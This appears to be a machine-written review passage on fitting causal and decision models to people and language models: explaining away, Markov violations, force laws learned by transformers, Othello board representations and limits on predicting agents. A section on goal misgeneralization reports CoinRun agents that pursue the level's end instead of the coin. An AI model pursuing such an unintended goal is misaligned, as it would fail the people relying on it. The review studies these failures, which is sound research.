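The human data come from an experiment that Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published in 2017. They taught 48 undergraduates a pair of causal claims from economics, meteorology or sociology, with a short explanation of the mechanism behind each claim. For example, some students learned that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students then answered eleven kinds of question on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely a society with low mobility and low urbanization is to have low interest in religion.

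Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, put the same questions to four language models. In place of the noisy-OR they used a logistic rule:

probability of E = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₀)))

Here an absent cause counts as −1 instead of 0. If the two strengths are equal, w₀ is therefore the log odds of the effect when exactly one cause is present, and not a leak. The researchers looked for the parameters that minimized the squared difference between predicted and actual answers. The table shows the version with equal strengths. The average parameters imply the figures for the effect and for explaining away:

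| Agent | Prior of each cause | Strength | Effect with no cause | With one | With both | Implied explaining away (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.53 | 1.06 | 23% | 71% | 95% | 18 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.45 | 1.74 | 6% | 68% | 99% | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 2.49 | 1% | 68% | 100% | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 32% | 81% | 97% | 16 | 21 |
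| Gemini-Pro | 0.63 | 1.09 | 28% | 78% | 97% | 14 | 27 |

In this version, only Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o have causal strengths much larger than people's, although Dettki, Lake and colleagues describe this as generally true of the language models. The fit capped strengths at 3, so GPT-4o's average of 2.49 may be too low.

The parameters for GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro are misleading, even though they resemble the human ones. Both systems judged one cause more likely when the other was also present, the reverse of explaining away. When the causal strengths are positive, neither the logistic rule nor the noisy-OR can produce this reversal, whatever the other parameters are, which is why the errors in the last column are large.

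### What is ideal when the problem states no strengths

The causal strengths have no ideal values here, unlike the two coefficients in the cage task, which are both ideally 1, because nobody has specified how often urbanization leads to mobility. A perfect reasoner could have any strengths, leak and priors between 0 and 1, depending on the world it was in. A good fit therefore shows only that an agent's answers cohere with some causal model of the stated shape (the "consistent" standard from earlier). GPT-4o's larger strengths are neither better nor worse than people's.

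By the same reasoning, weak explaining away is not an error in itself. With priors of 0.5, strengths of 0.4 and a leak of 0.3, the ideal amount is only 10 points, and people in the 2017 experiment showed 9. To call their weak explaining away a mistake, we need evidence from their other answers that they assumed stronger causes.

Other tests do have right answers. Questions in the CLadder benchmark, for example, state all the probabilities needed to answer them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested recent systems on newly generated questions of this type and reports that GPT-5.5 answered 81% correctly overall, and between 57% and 97% depending on the type of question. These questions test whether a system can calculate, but show little about what it assumes when the numbers are missing. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses one set of problems to measure both whether a model's probabilities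 agree with each other and, separately, how accurate its answers are.

Researchers can also measure the assumed strengths directly. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 simulated data on whether a protein switches on a gene and asked it to estimate the causal strengths. They used its estimates to simulate the next data set and repeated the process for twelve rounds. If the system updates roughly by Bayes' rule, the estimates gradually stop depending on the first data set and come to reflect its prior. GPT-4's prior looked much like people's, although the researchers could compare the two only by eye. This doesn't contradict the gap in the table, because the table covers GPT-4o and different stories, but it is a reason to ask whether the gap comes partly from how the agents answered.

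The response scale is one possible explanation. People moved a slider that started at 50, while the language models typed a number. For example, a person might assume strengths of 0.8 and a leak of 0.1, but move every answer halfway toward 50. The answers for no cause and one cause would become 30 and 66, which match a leak of 0.30 and a strength of 0.51, and explaining away would fall from 35 points to 18. The causal model has no separate step from belief to response, so its fitted parameters do not distinguish this person from one who assumes weaker causes.

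### Are people's answers coherent?

The slider can't be the whole explanation, because people's answers are inconsistent with one another. Their average parameters imply 18 points of explaining away, twice what they showed. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes the same shortfall in another experiment, which compared people's answers with a causal model fitted to each person. Compressing the answers would lower explaining away, but it would also lower the strengths inferred from the other questions. In the slider example, a noisy-OR with the apparent leak and strength implies about 13 points of explaining away, so the person would seem to explain away too much.

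In the 2017 experiment, people also judged one cause more likely when the other was present, even without information about the effect. Researchers call this failure to treat the causes as independent a Markov violation. Neither causal model can produce it with any parameter values, so it counts as error in the fit.

An experiment with known strengths gives stronger evidence that people make a real mistake. Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, showed 51 students 32 cases generated by a noisy-OR with priors and strengths of 0.5 and no leak. They told the students that no other variables mattered and paid them for correct answers. When the effect was present, the results were:

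| Second cause | Correct probability of the first cause | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Unknown | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Absent | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The students did not explain away at all. The correct answer of 1.00 rests on only four cases, so some caution was reasonable. But a learner who applied the coin-toss rule from the section on belief weight would still answer 5/6 (0.83) when the second cause is absent and 7/12 (0.58) when it is present. The students treated the causes as independent when they knew nothing about the effect (0.52 against 0.51), so a general habit of linking the causes does not obviously explain their failure.

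People may not notice a small ideal change in a cause's probability. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, told 37 people the strengths and priors, and asked only whether a cause had become more likely, less likely or neither. When the second cause was present, the ideal drop averaged about 4 points, and people did not choose "lower" significantly more often than "same". When it was absent, the ideal rise averaged 16 points, and significantly more people chose "higher" than "same". Small ideal changes can't explain Rottman and Hastie's result, where the ideal difference was 40 points.

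Rehder favors an explanation called the mutation sampler, which he developed with Zachary Davis. In this model, a reasoner starts by imagining a state of the world in which all the variables are present or all are absent, then moves to similar states by changing one variable at a time, visiting probable states more often. The visits match the true probabilities and the answers are ideal after very many steps, but a reasoner who takes only a few gives the starting states too much weight. As a result, the causes seem to occur together and explaining away is too weak.

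A longer chain, meaning more states sampled, is therefore always closer to the ideal. Dettki, Lake and colleagues estimated the chain length at 3.7 for people, 2.2 for GPT-3.5, 2.9 for Gemini-Pro, 4.3 for Claude 3 Opus and 5.2 for GPT-4o. After allowing for the extra parameter, including chain length improved the model's fit for people and every AI system except GPT-4o. It cut the average error for GPT-3.5 from 19 points to 14. GPT-4o's answers implied a slight negative relation between the causes, which a sampler with these starting points would not produce.

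The mutation sampler has passed a harder test with people than with language models. It predicts that Markov violations will vanish in a certain network with four causal links if one link is inhibitory (the cause makes its effect less likely), because no starting state then fits all the claims. Rehder tested this prediction with people, and the violations vanished. For language models, the only evidence is the improvement in fit, which doesn't show that they sample anything.

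### Strengths and leaks in more recent systems

Dettki's *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) extended the comparison to more than 20 language models and replaced the logistic rule with the leaky noisy-OR. Of the 30 systems it reports on, which include GPT-5 at different settings, 27 explained away and 24 did so more strongly than people did. The systems that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent had leaks between 0 and 0.1, strengths between 0.75 and 0.99, and priors in the middle of the range. Those with weak explaining away or Markov violations had leaks between 0.15 and 0.62 and strengths between 0.25 and 0.82.

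Dettki measured coherence by fitting the model to ten of the eleven kinds of question and predicting answers to the remaining one. The predictions explained 94% of the variance for people and up to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human figure seems to come from the pooled answers of 48 people. The earlier study fitted the model to each person separately, and the correlation between a person's answers and the fitted model averaged 0.77, or about 59% of the variance. The logistic rule and the lack of held-out questions make the two figures hard to compare exactly, but an individual is probably much less coherent than the group.

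Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, summarized the fitted noisy-OR in one number, the average strength minus the leak. This number is 0.7 for the example at the start of this section. The maximum, 1, means that a stated cause always produces the effect and nothing else does. Most of the language models scored above people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. The researchers call this rule-following, and suggest that people allow more for causes that the story doesn't mention.

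Both readings of the story are legitimate, since the prompts never say whether other causes exist. Dettki warns that a low leak is not always best. It would be dangerous for a doctor to assume that the two diseases on a list are the only possible causes of a cough. Rottman and Hastie's instruction that nothing else mattered would settle which reading is correct, and researchers could add it to half of the prompts to see whether an agent's leak falls when it should.

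### Written reasoning and irrelevant text

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, mainly helped the least coherent systems. In Dettki's study, the median share of variance explained rose only from 93.3% to 94.1%, but the lowest rose from 28% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest score without written reasoning, and its rank correlation with people's judgments also rose by 0.50, to 0.85. The effect on particular errors was mixed. Claude 3 Haiku began to explain away, while GPT-4o and o3-mini explained away slightly less than before. Eight systems had Markov violations when they answered directly. Written reasoning reduced most of these but made Claude 3.5 Haiku's worse.

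Dettki, Wu and Rehder also tested prompts with random strings of characters as variable names, and prompts with irrelevant text added, either filler or sentences from a different story. Irrelevant text reduced explaining away in many systems, made Markov violations more common and worsened the fit, especially when the names were also random. Written reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across all eight combinations of names, added text and prompting, so its parameters are structurally stable across these wordings, though only for this one causal structure. No people answered the altered prompts, so irrelevant text might distract them just as much.

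### Knowledge of economics and weather

In the 2025 study by Dettki, Lake and colleagues, letting the two causes have different strengths slightly improved the fit to all four language models' judgments, but not to people's. The two strengths differed by at least 0.45 on average for the language models, compared with 0.12 for people. The researchers conclude that the language models drew on knowledge of economics, weather and society.

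The evidence for this is weak. Allowing unequal strengths improved the Akaike criterion by only 0.8 to 2.3, and a system that reacted erratically to wording would also appear to have unequal strengths. Dettki, Wu and Rehder later found no significant differences between the three domains in any system's answers. But they tested whether answers in one domain tend to be higher than in another, and a system that treats one cause as stronger and the other as weaker would give higher answers to some questions and lower answers to others. The two results are therefore compatible.

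If the systems did use such knowledge, that was not necessarily a mistake. The story doesn't specify how reliably urbanization causes mobility, so an agent that knows something about the subject has good reason to use that knowledge. Rehder and Waldmann chose topics that students knew little about, so the agents may differ in what they know rather than in how they reason.

Some prompts claimed that high urbanization causes low mobility, and the instructions asked the reader to assume a world that works as described. An agent that assigned a weak effect to this claim because it sounded false would be violating the instructions by letting its own knowledge override the prompt. Comparing the causal strengths fitted to each claim and its reverse would show whether this happens.

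Independence is harder to judge. The phrase "independently bring about" in the later prompts describes how each cause acts on the effect, not whether the causes occur together. An agent might reasonably suppose that highly urban societies tend to be less religious, and its Markov violation would then reflect a belief about the world. Random names rule out this explanation, and most language models kept the causes independent whether the names were random or meaningful.

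### How much depends on the formula

Dettki, Lake and colleagues report that the logistic rule consistently fitted their data better than the noisy-OR. The later studies switched to the noisy-OR anyway, and Dettki says one benefit is that explaining away and Markov violations can be measured more clearly. The switch changes what "strength" means. A logistic strength is how far a cause moves the log odds of the effect, while a noisy-OR strength is the share of cases in which the cause produces the effect, among those where the effect would not otherwise occur.

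We can use the logistic estimates in the table to calculate equivalent noisy-OR strengths. For people, adding one cause raises the probability of the effect from 23% to 71%, which corresponds to a noisy-OR strength of 0.63. For GPT-4o, the probability rises from 1% to 68%, a strength of 0.68. The noisy-OR strengths are therefore nearly equal, although the logistic strengths differ by a factor of more than two. Most of the difference between people and GPT-4o is now in the leak. Adding a second cause gives higher strengths, 0.84 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o, because the logistic rule makes a cause stronger, in noisy-OR terms, when the other is already present. A noisy-OR model fitted directly would need a single strength for both steps, somewhere between these values.

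The two rules also disagree when the effect is absent. Under the noisy-OR, the causes then remain independent, as Cruz and colleagues stress. Under the logistic rule, people's average parameters imply that the first cause has a 15% chance of being present when the second is present and 29% when it is absent. Dettki, Lake and colleagues found no such drop in people's answers, which favors the noisy-OR on this question but isn't decisive, because a tendency to think that causes occur together could cancel the drop.

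The choice of formula hardly matters for an agent that treats the stated causes as nearly certain to work. A logistic model with w₁, w₂ and w₀ all equal to 3 and a noisy-OR with a leak of 0.05 and strengths of 0.95 both give the effect a probability of about 5% with no cause, 95% with one and 100% with both. The description of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a strict rule-follower is therefore safer than any claim about how much stronger GPT-4o considers causes to be than people do. The amounts of explaining away and the Markov violations are safer still, because the researchers calculated them directly from the answers.

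## When parameters reveal failures that accuracy hides

Figures calculated directly from an agent's answers are often safer than fitted parameters, so a fitted model needs some other advantage. It can predict how the agent will behave in untested conditions.

A researcher can test this claim by fitting the parameters in one set of conditions, using them to predict the agent's success rate in another set, and then measuring that rate. The researcher compares this prediction with one based on accuracy or efficiency alone, such as one that assumes the agent's decision efficiency will stay the same. If the parameters don't give predictions closer to the measured rates on average, across several agents and conditions, they have not revealed anything useful that accuracy hid.

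### An agent that ignores the prior

Suppose that 2/3 of the balls in the first cage are marked and 1/3 in the second, and that the subject sees three draws. Each marked ball doubles the odds of the first cage and each unmarked ball halves them. An agent with a prior coefficient of 0, an evidence coefficient of 1 and no noise names the first cage after two or three marked balls. It is right whenever at least two of the three balls are of the kind more common in the cage they came from, which has a probability of

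3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) + (2/3)³ = 20/27 ≈ 74.1%

The prior does not appear in this formula, so the agent wins 74.1% of trials at every prior. At a prior of 0.5, this is the best possible win rate.

At a prior of 0.1, the starting odds are 1/9. Even three marked balls raise them only to 8/9, so the ideal reasoner always names the second cage and wins 90% of the time. The agent names the first cage on 31% of trials and is wrong on three quarters of those. Its success rate alone would show no change. Assuming that its efficiency stayed at 100% would lead to a prediction of 90%, while the coefficients correctly predict 74.1%.

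A tester who keeps the prior at 0.5 cannot estimate the prior coefficient, so the test has to vary whatever will vary in deployment. But a tester who can set the prior to 0.1 will see the poor result directly and has little need to fit a model.

Parameters are most useful when the tester can vary the prior, but not as far as deployment will. Suppose the test uses priors of 0.4 and 0.6, and compares a noisy Bayesian with an agent that ignores the prior. Both have decision noise of 0.2:

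| | Noisy Bayesian | Ignores the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Names the first cage after two marked balls, prior 0.4 | 67% | 84% |
| Names the first cage after two marked balls, prior 0.6 | 92% | 84% |
| Agrees with Bayes' rule, priors 0.4 and 0.6 | 86% | 89% |
| Success rate, priors 0.4 and 0.6 | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| Success rate, prior 0.1 | 88.6% | 70.0% |

In the test, the agents' success rates are so close that telling them apart would take more than 30,000 trials per agent, and the defective agent scores slightly higher. But about twenty trials with two marked balls at each prior would usually show whether an agent responds to the prior. The fitted coefficients then predict the gap of nearly 19 points at a prior of 0.1.

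The prediction depends on the agent's choices having some noise and on its prior coefficient staying the same at a prior of 0.1. Without noise, an agent that ignores the prior makes the same choices as the ideal reasoner at every prior between 1/3 and 2/3, so its choices in the test show only that its prior coefficient is less than about 1.7 times its evidence coefficient. Asking for probabilities would solve this, because after two marked balls the agent would say 0.67 at both priors, while the ideal answers are 0.57 and 0.75. The prior coefficient might also change, because an agent might disregard a prior of 0.4 for being close to even but still notice a prior of 0.1.

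### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong parameters

Answers and parameters can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations:

| | Right coefficients | Wrong coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | The ideal reasoner on most trials | The agent that ignores the prior, when the prior is 0.5 |
| Wrong answers | The ideal reasoner when the draws are misleading | The agent that ignores the prior, when the prior is 0.1 |

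At a prior of 0.5, the ideal reasoner names the wrong cage on 26% of trials because three draws are weak evidence. Its success rate there is 74.1%, the same as the defective agent's at a prior of 0.1. Two systems tested on different mixtures of problems can therefore have equal scores even if only one is defective. Decision efficiency corrects for this, since it is 100% for the ideal reasoner and 82% for the defective agent.

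Some wrong coefficients never cause an error when the prizes are equal, as with the noiseless agent described earlier whose two coefficients are both 2. Others lower accuracy only slightly. With a prior of 0.1, an agent that gives the prior half its proper weight (a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1) names the first cage only after three marked balls and wins 89.6% of trials, 0.4 percentage points below the ideal. Reducing the coefficient from 0.5 to 0 lowers the win rate by more than 15 points. Distance from the ideal parameters is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself. The researcher has to convert it into a predicted loss for particular conditions and prizes.

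### Accurate orbits and a wrong force law

Planetary motion is well suited to finding right answers that rest on the wrong basis, because the law behind it is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

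The researchers then trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. To find what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, and none resembled Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance at all. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases, and the same search found Newton's law in all five samples of its predictions.

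This study shares some features with a parameter comparison. It has a known ideal, and a control that shows that the procedure can find it. But it has no shared model, because the program could choose almost any formula. A parameter comparison would have fitted something like

force = G × m₁^α × m₂^β / r^κ

and compared the fitted α, β and κ with the ideal values of 1, 1 and 2. A κ of 1.6, for example, would mean that doubling the distance divides the force by 3 instead of 4, which is a definite prediction about new orbits. If the network's predictions didn't fit this equation, the researchers would learn that too, from the size of the errors.

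Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it didn't learn Newton's law. All five samples came from the same further-trained network, and when no short formula fits the numbers well, small differences between samples can change which formula the search returns. The network also made its force predictions after additional training, so they show what it learns easily and not necessarily how it calculated the orbits.

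*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the network may have used a different but sound method. The study found that the original network had an inaccurate map of space. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols were neighbors. A linear readout of its representations of these symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The study then trained new networks on the coordinates themselves. In a network given only the last two positions, a linear readout recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the size and shape of the elliptical orbit was 0.998.

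The network with the longer record seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, which is closer to Kepler's method than to Newton's. It also predicted orbits more accurately. Its parameters are wrong by the standard of Newton's law, but its method is correct for an undisturbed planet. The two methods would make different predictions if a collision knocked the planet onto a new orbit, because positions from before the collision would mislead a network that fits one ellipse to the whole record. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

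### Othello and the prediction of new tasks

In a study of the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues came closer to testing whether a deeper measure predicts new failures. They trained five kinds of network to predict moves from game records. Each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time. Yet when they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. A network can therefore predict legal moves without representing the board exactly.

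The researchers measured how much a network relies on the board by repeatedly training it on small sets of examples in which a random label depended only on the position of the pieces. They checked whether it gave the same answer to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and different answers to sequences that lead to different boards. They combined these two scores into a ratio. They also trained the networks on three new tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces, and concluded that networks with better scores do better on new tasks.

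The published numbers do not support this conclusion. Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between the ratio and performance on the new tasks, but without their signs. When recalculated from the scores of all ten networks (each kind with and without training on Othello moves), the correlations with accuracy have the reported sizes but are negative, so a higher ratio goes with lower accuracy. Much of this comes from one untrained network with an extreme ratio, but the pattern also holds among the five trained networks, where the simplest recurrent network has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks.

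Among the five trained networks, ordinary accuracy, measured as the share of legal moves, predicted accuracy on the new tasks better than the score for treating equal boards equally. The score correlated with accuracy on the new tasks at 0.36 to 0.49. The share of legal moves correlated at 0.93 to 0.98, even though it differed by less than one percentage point between networks. Five networks are too few for a firm conclusion, and a well-trained network may simply do better at everything.

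The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five planets, with the force at ten of the 450 times in each orbit, and asked them to predict the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, so the result doesn't show that the models cannot apply Newton's law when they know it is relevant.

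### Goals that training leaves open

Training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, just as a fixed prior leaves the prior coefficient undetermined. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

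Suppose the agent values the coin at c and the end of the level at e. The agent reached both in every successful training level, so the training rewards and its behavior depended only on the sum c + e. Testing on the same kind of level would not separate the two values either, because an agent trying to reach the coin and an agent trying to go right would both score very well. Langosco and colleagues liken this to the difficulty, described earlier, of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior.

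Even a success rate from the new levels can be hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin had been moved, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The baseline rate is this high because a character that crosses the level often runs into the coin by accident. The first agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

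In this game, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior on the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region in the top right corner of a maze game, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. How much variation a test needs therefore depends on the task and on what is easy for the agent to learn.

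In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although training had not determined whether color or shape mattered. In a separate test, the wall at the end of a CoinRun level was made permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. A goal fitted to this agent's actions ("go right") would therefore differ from one read from its reward estimates ("reach the wall").

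Langosco and colleagues also propose a fitted model of such failures. They compare the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with the path's probability under a set of policies without goals. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The method distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but it used paths from the changed environment, so it classified failures only after they had happened.

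### How far behavior can determine future choices

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* studies what an observer can predict without assuming particular equations for the agent, though it makes other strong assumptions. The agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world, and it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in that model. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer sees the outcomes of every available decision and knows what the agent is trying to maximize.

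The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have the higher level. Treatment 1 cures all patients at the higher level, and treatment 0 cures half of them. The system will now choose for patients who take a second drug that puts everyone at the higher level. Which treatment will it choose?

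For the 40% who would have had that value anyway, the drug changes nothing. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens when the drug changes their blood pressure, and the system's model could imply any result from no cures to a cure for all of them. The system's expected cure rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for treatment 1 and from 20% to 80% for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. The expected benefit of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points.

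The paper proves that this range is exact, meaning that some causal model consistent with all the observations produces each end of it. The range shrinks when the new condition is already common. If the cure rates were the same but more than two thirds of patients already had the higher value, the worst case for treatment 1 would be better than the best case for treatment 0, and the observer could be sure the system would choose treatment 1. Observing the system in several environments can also narrow the range.

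If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of past behavior rules out any decision. Weaker assumptions about the agent also widen the range. If the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a standard measure of the difference between distributions), the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −40 to −55 points. If its probabilities are exact but it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with a good measured result at least 90% of the time, the worst case is −64 points.

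Much of a fitted model's precision comes from its assumptions. The cage model predicts a single success rate at a prior of 0.1 from choices at priors of 0.4 and 0.6 because it assumes that the same equation and coefficients apply everywhere. The bounds make no such assumption about new conditions, and often leave both decisions open. They are most useful for safety when they rule out a dangerous decision, since an observer may not need to know exactly what an agent will do instead. Further assumptions can tighten the bounds. In the medical example, knowing that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common causes, once some observed variable is taken into account, would narrow the range.

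### Why not simply test the new conditions?

Direct testing is often the better choice. A hundred trials at a prior of 0.1 would usually reveal an agent that ignores the prior, because it would win about 74 when an ideal reasoner would win about 90. The tester doesn't need to choose equations, check that the data determine the parameters, or worry about misspecification. Some of the clearest hidden differences between agents have come from well-chosen comparisons that need no full model. In one, agents gave equal answers but diverged after seeing the same new evidence. In another, two agents had similar success rates, but one lost more in search and the other lost more in inference. Guiomar and colleagues describe language models' weakness in searching for evidence as "invisible to accuracy alone", but they measured it without fitting parameters.

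A model is useful because the number of conditions grows quickly. Nine priors, five pairs of cages and ten sample sizes make 450 combinations, which would take 45,000 trials at a hundred each. A model with four or five parameters, fitted to a dozen of these combinations, gives predictions for all of them. Fitting can take little data when the model suits the agent. Mu and colleagues note that a few dozen observations are enough for their four-parameter model to choose almost exactly as an ideal reasoner does. A model also helps when conditions are too rare or dangerous to test, or when the tester may not know in advance which combination will occur.

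This argument requires stable parameters, and the stability tests described earlier mostly failed. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't always invalidate the argument, because the size of the prediction error matters more than whether the parameters are exactly equal. The predictions were still good enough to use for the Wisconsin students, but not for GPT-3.5.

Fitted parameters therefore seem most useful for deciding what to test next. For example, a low prior coefficient is a reason to test extreme priors, where the predicted loss is largest. If the agent fails there by about the predicted amount, the model's predictions for the conditions in between become more credible. If it doesn't, the model was wrong for that agent, and the tester learns this from a few hundred trials before relying on the model.

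### Which studies tested a prediction

Several of the studies covered so far predicted something outside the data they used for fitting, but they differ in how new the conditions were:

| Study | Fitted to | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Six-ball design | Seven-ball design | Fairly accurate for students, poor for GPT-3.5 |
| Barua and colleagues | Blurred images and passages with replaced words | Blacked-out pixels and weaker passages | About as good as refitting |
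| Bigelow and colleagues | Some conditions of a task | Conditions left out | Correlation of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B |
| Dettki | Ten kinds of causal question | The eleventh kind | 94% of variance for people, up to 99% for a language model |
| Guiomar and colleagues | Some games | Other games of the same kind | Better than a simple baseline for all 38 agents |

The first two come closest to a real test because the new conditions changed the task or the kind of evidence. Predicting other games of the same kind shows that a model has fitted more than chance variation, but it is little evidence that the model would predict well under new conditions. Li and colleagues' advance predictions tested whether findings carry over from smaller language models to larger ones, not whether one system's parameters carry over between conditions.

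Zhang and colleagues studied exploration, and Ge and colleagues studied gambles. Both groups used parameters only to describe how people and language models differed in the conditions tested. Those differences may be real, but neither group used the parameters to predict failures in other conditions.

Even the stronger studies did not report whether parameters predict new failures better than accuracy does. Guiomar and colleagues have data that would allow a modest test of this. The success of their eight language models with extended reasoning rose by an average of 40 percentage points between games of 2 presses and games of 15. Across all their language-model conditions, final sharpness alone accounts for 63% of the variation in inference loss, but both were measured on the same games. Researchers could fit the shared model only to games of up to eight presses, use it to predict each agent's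 success in longer games, and check whether those predictions have smaller errors than predictions based on the agent's success in the short games.
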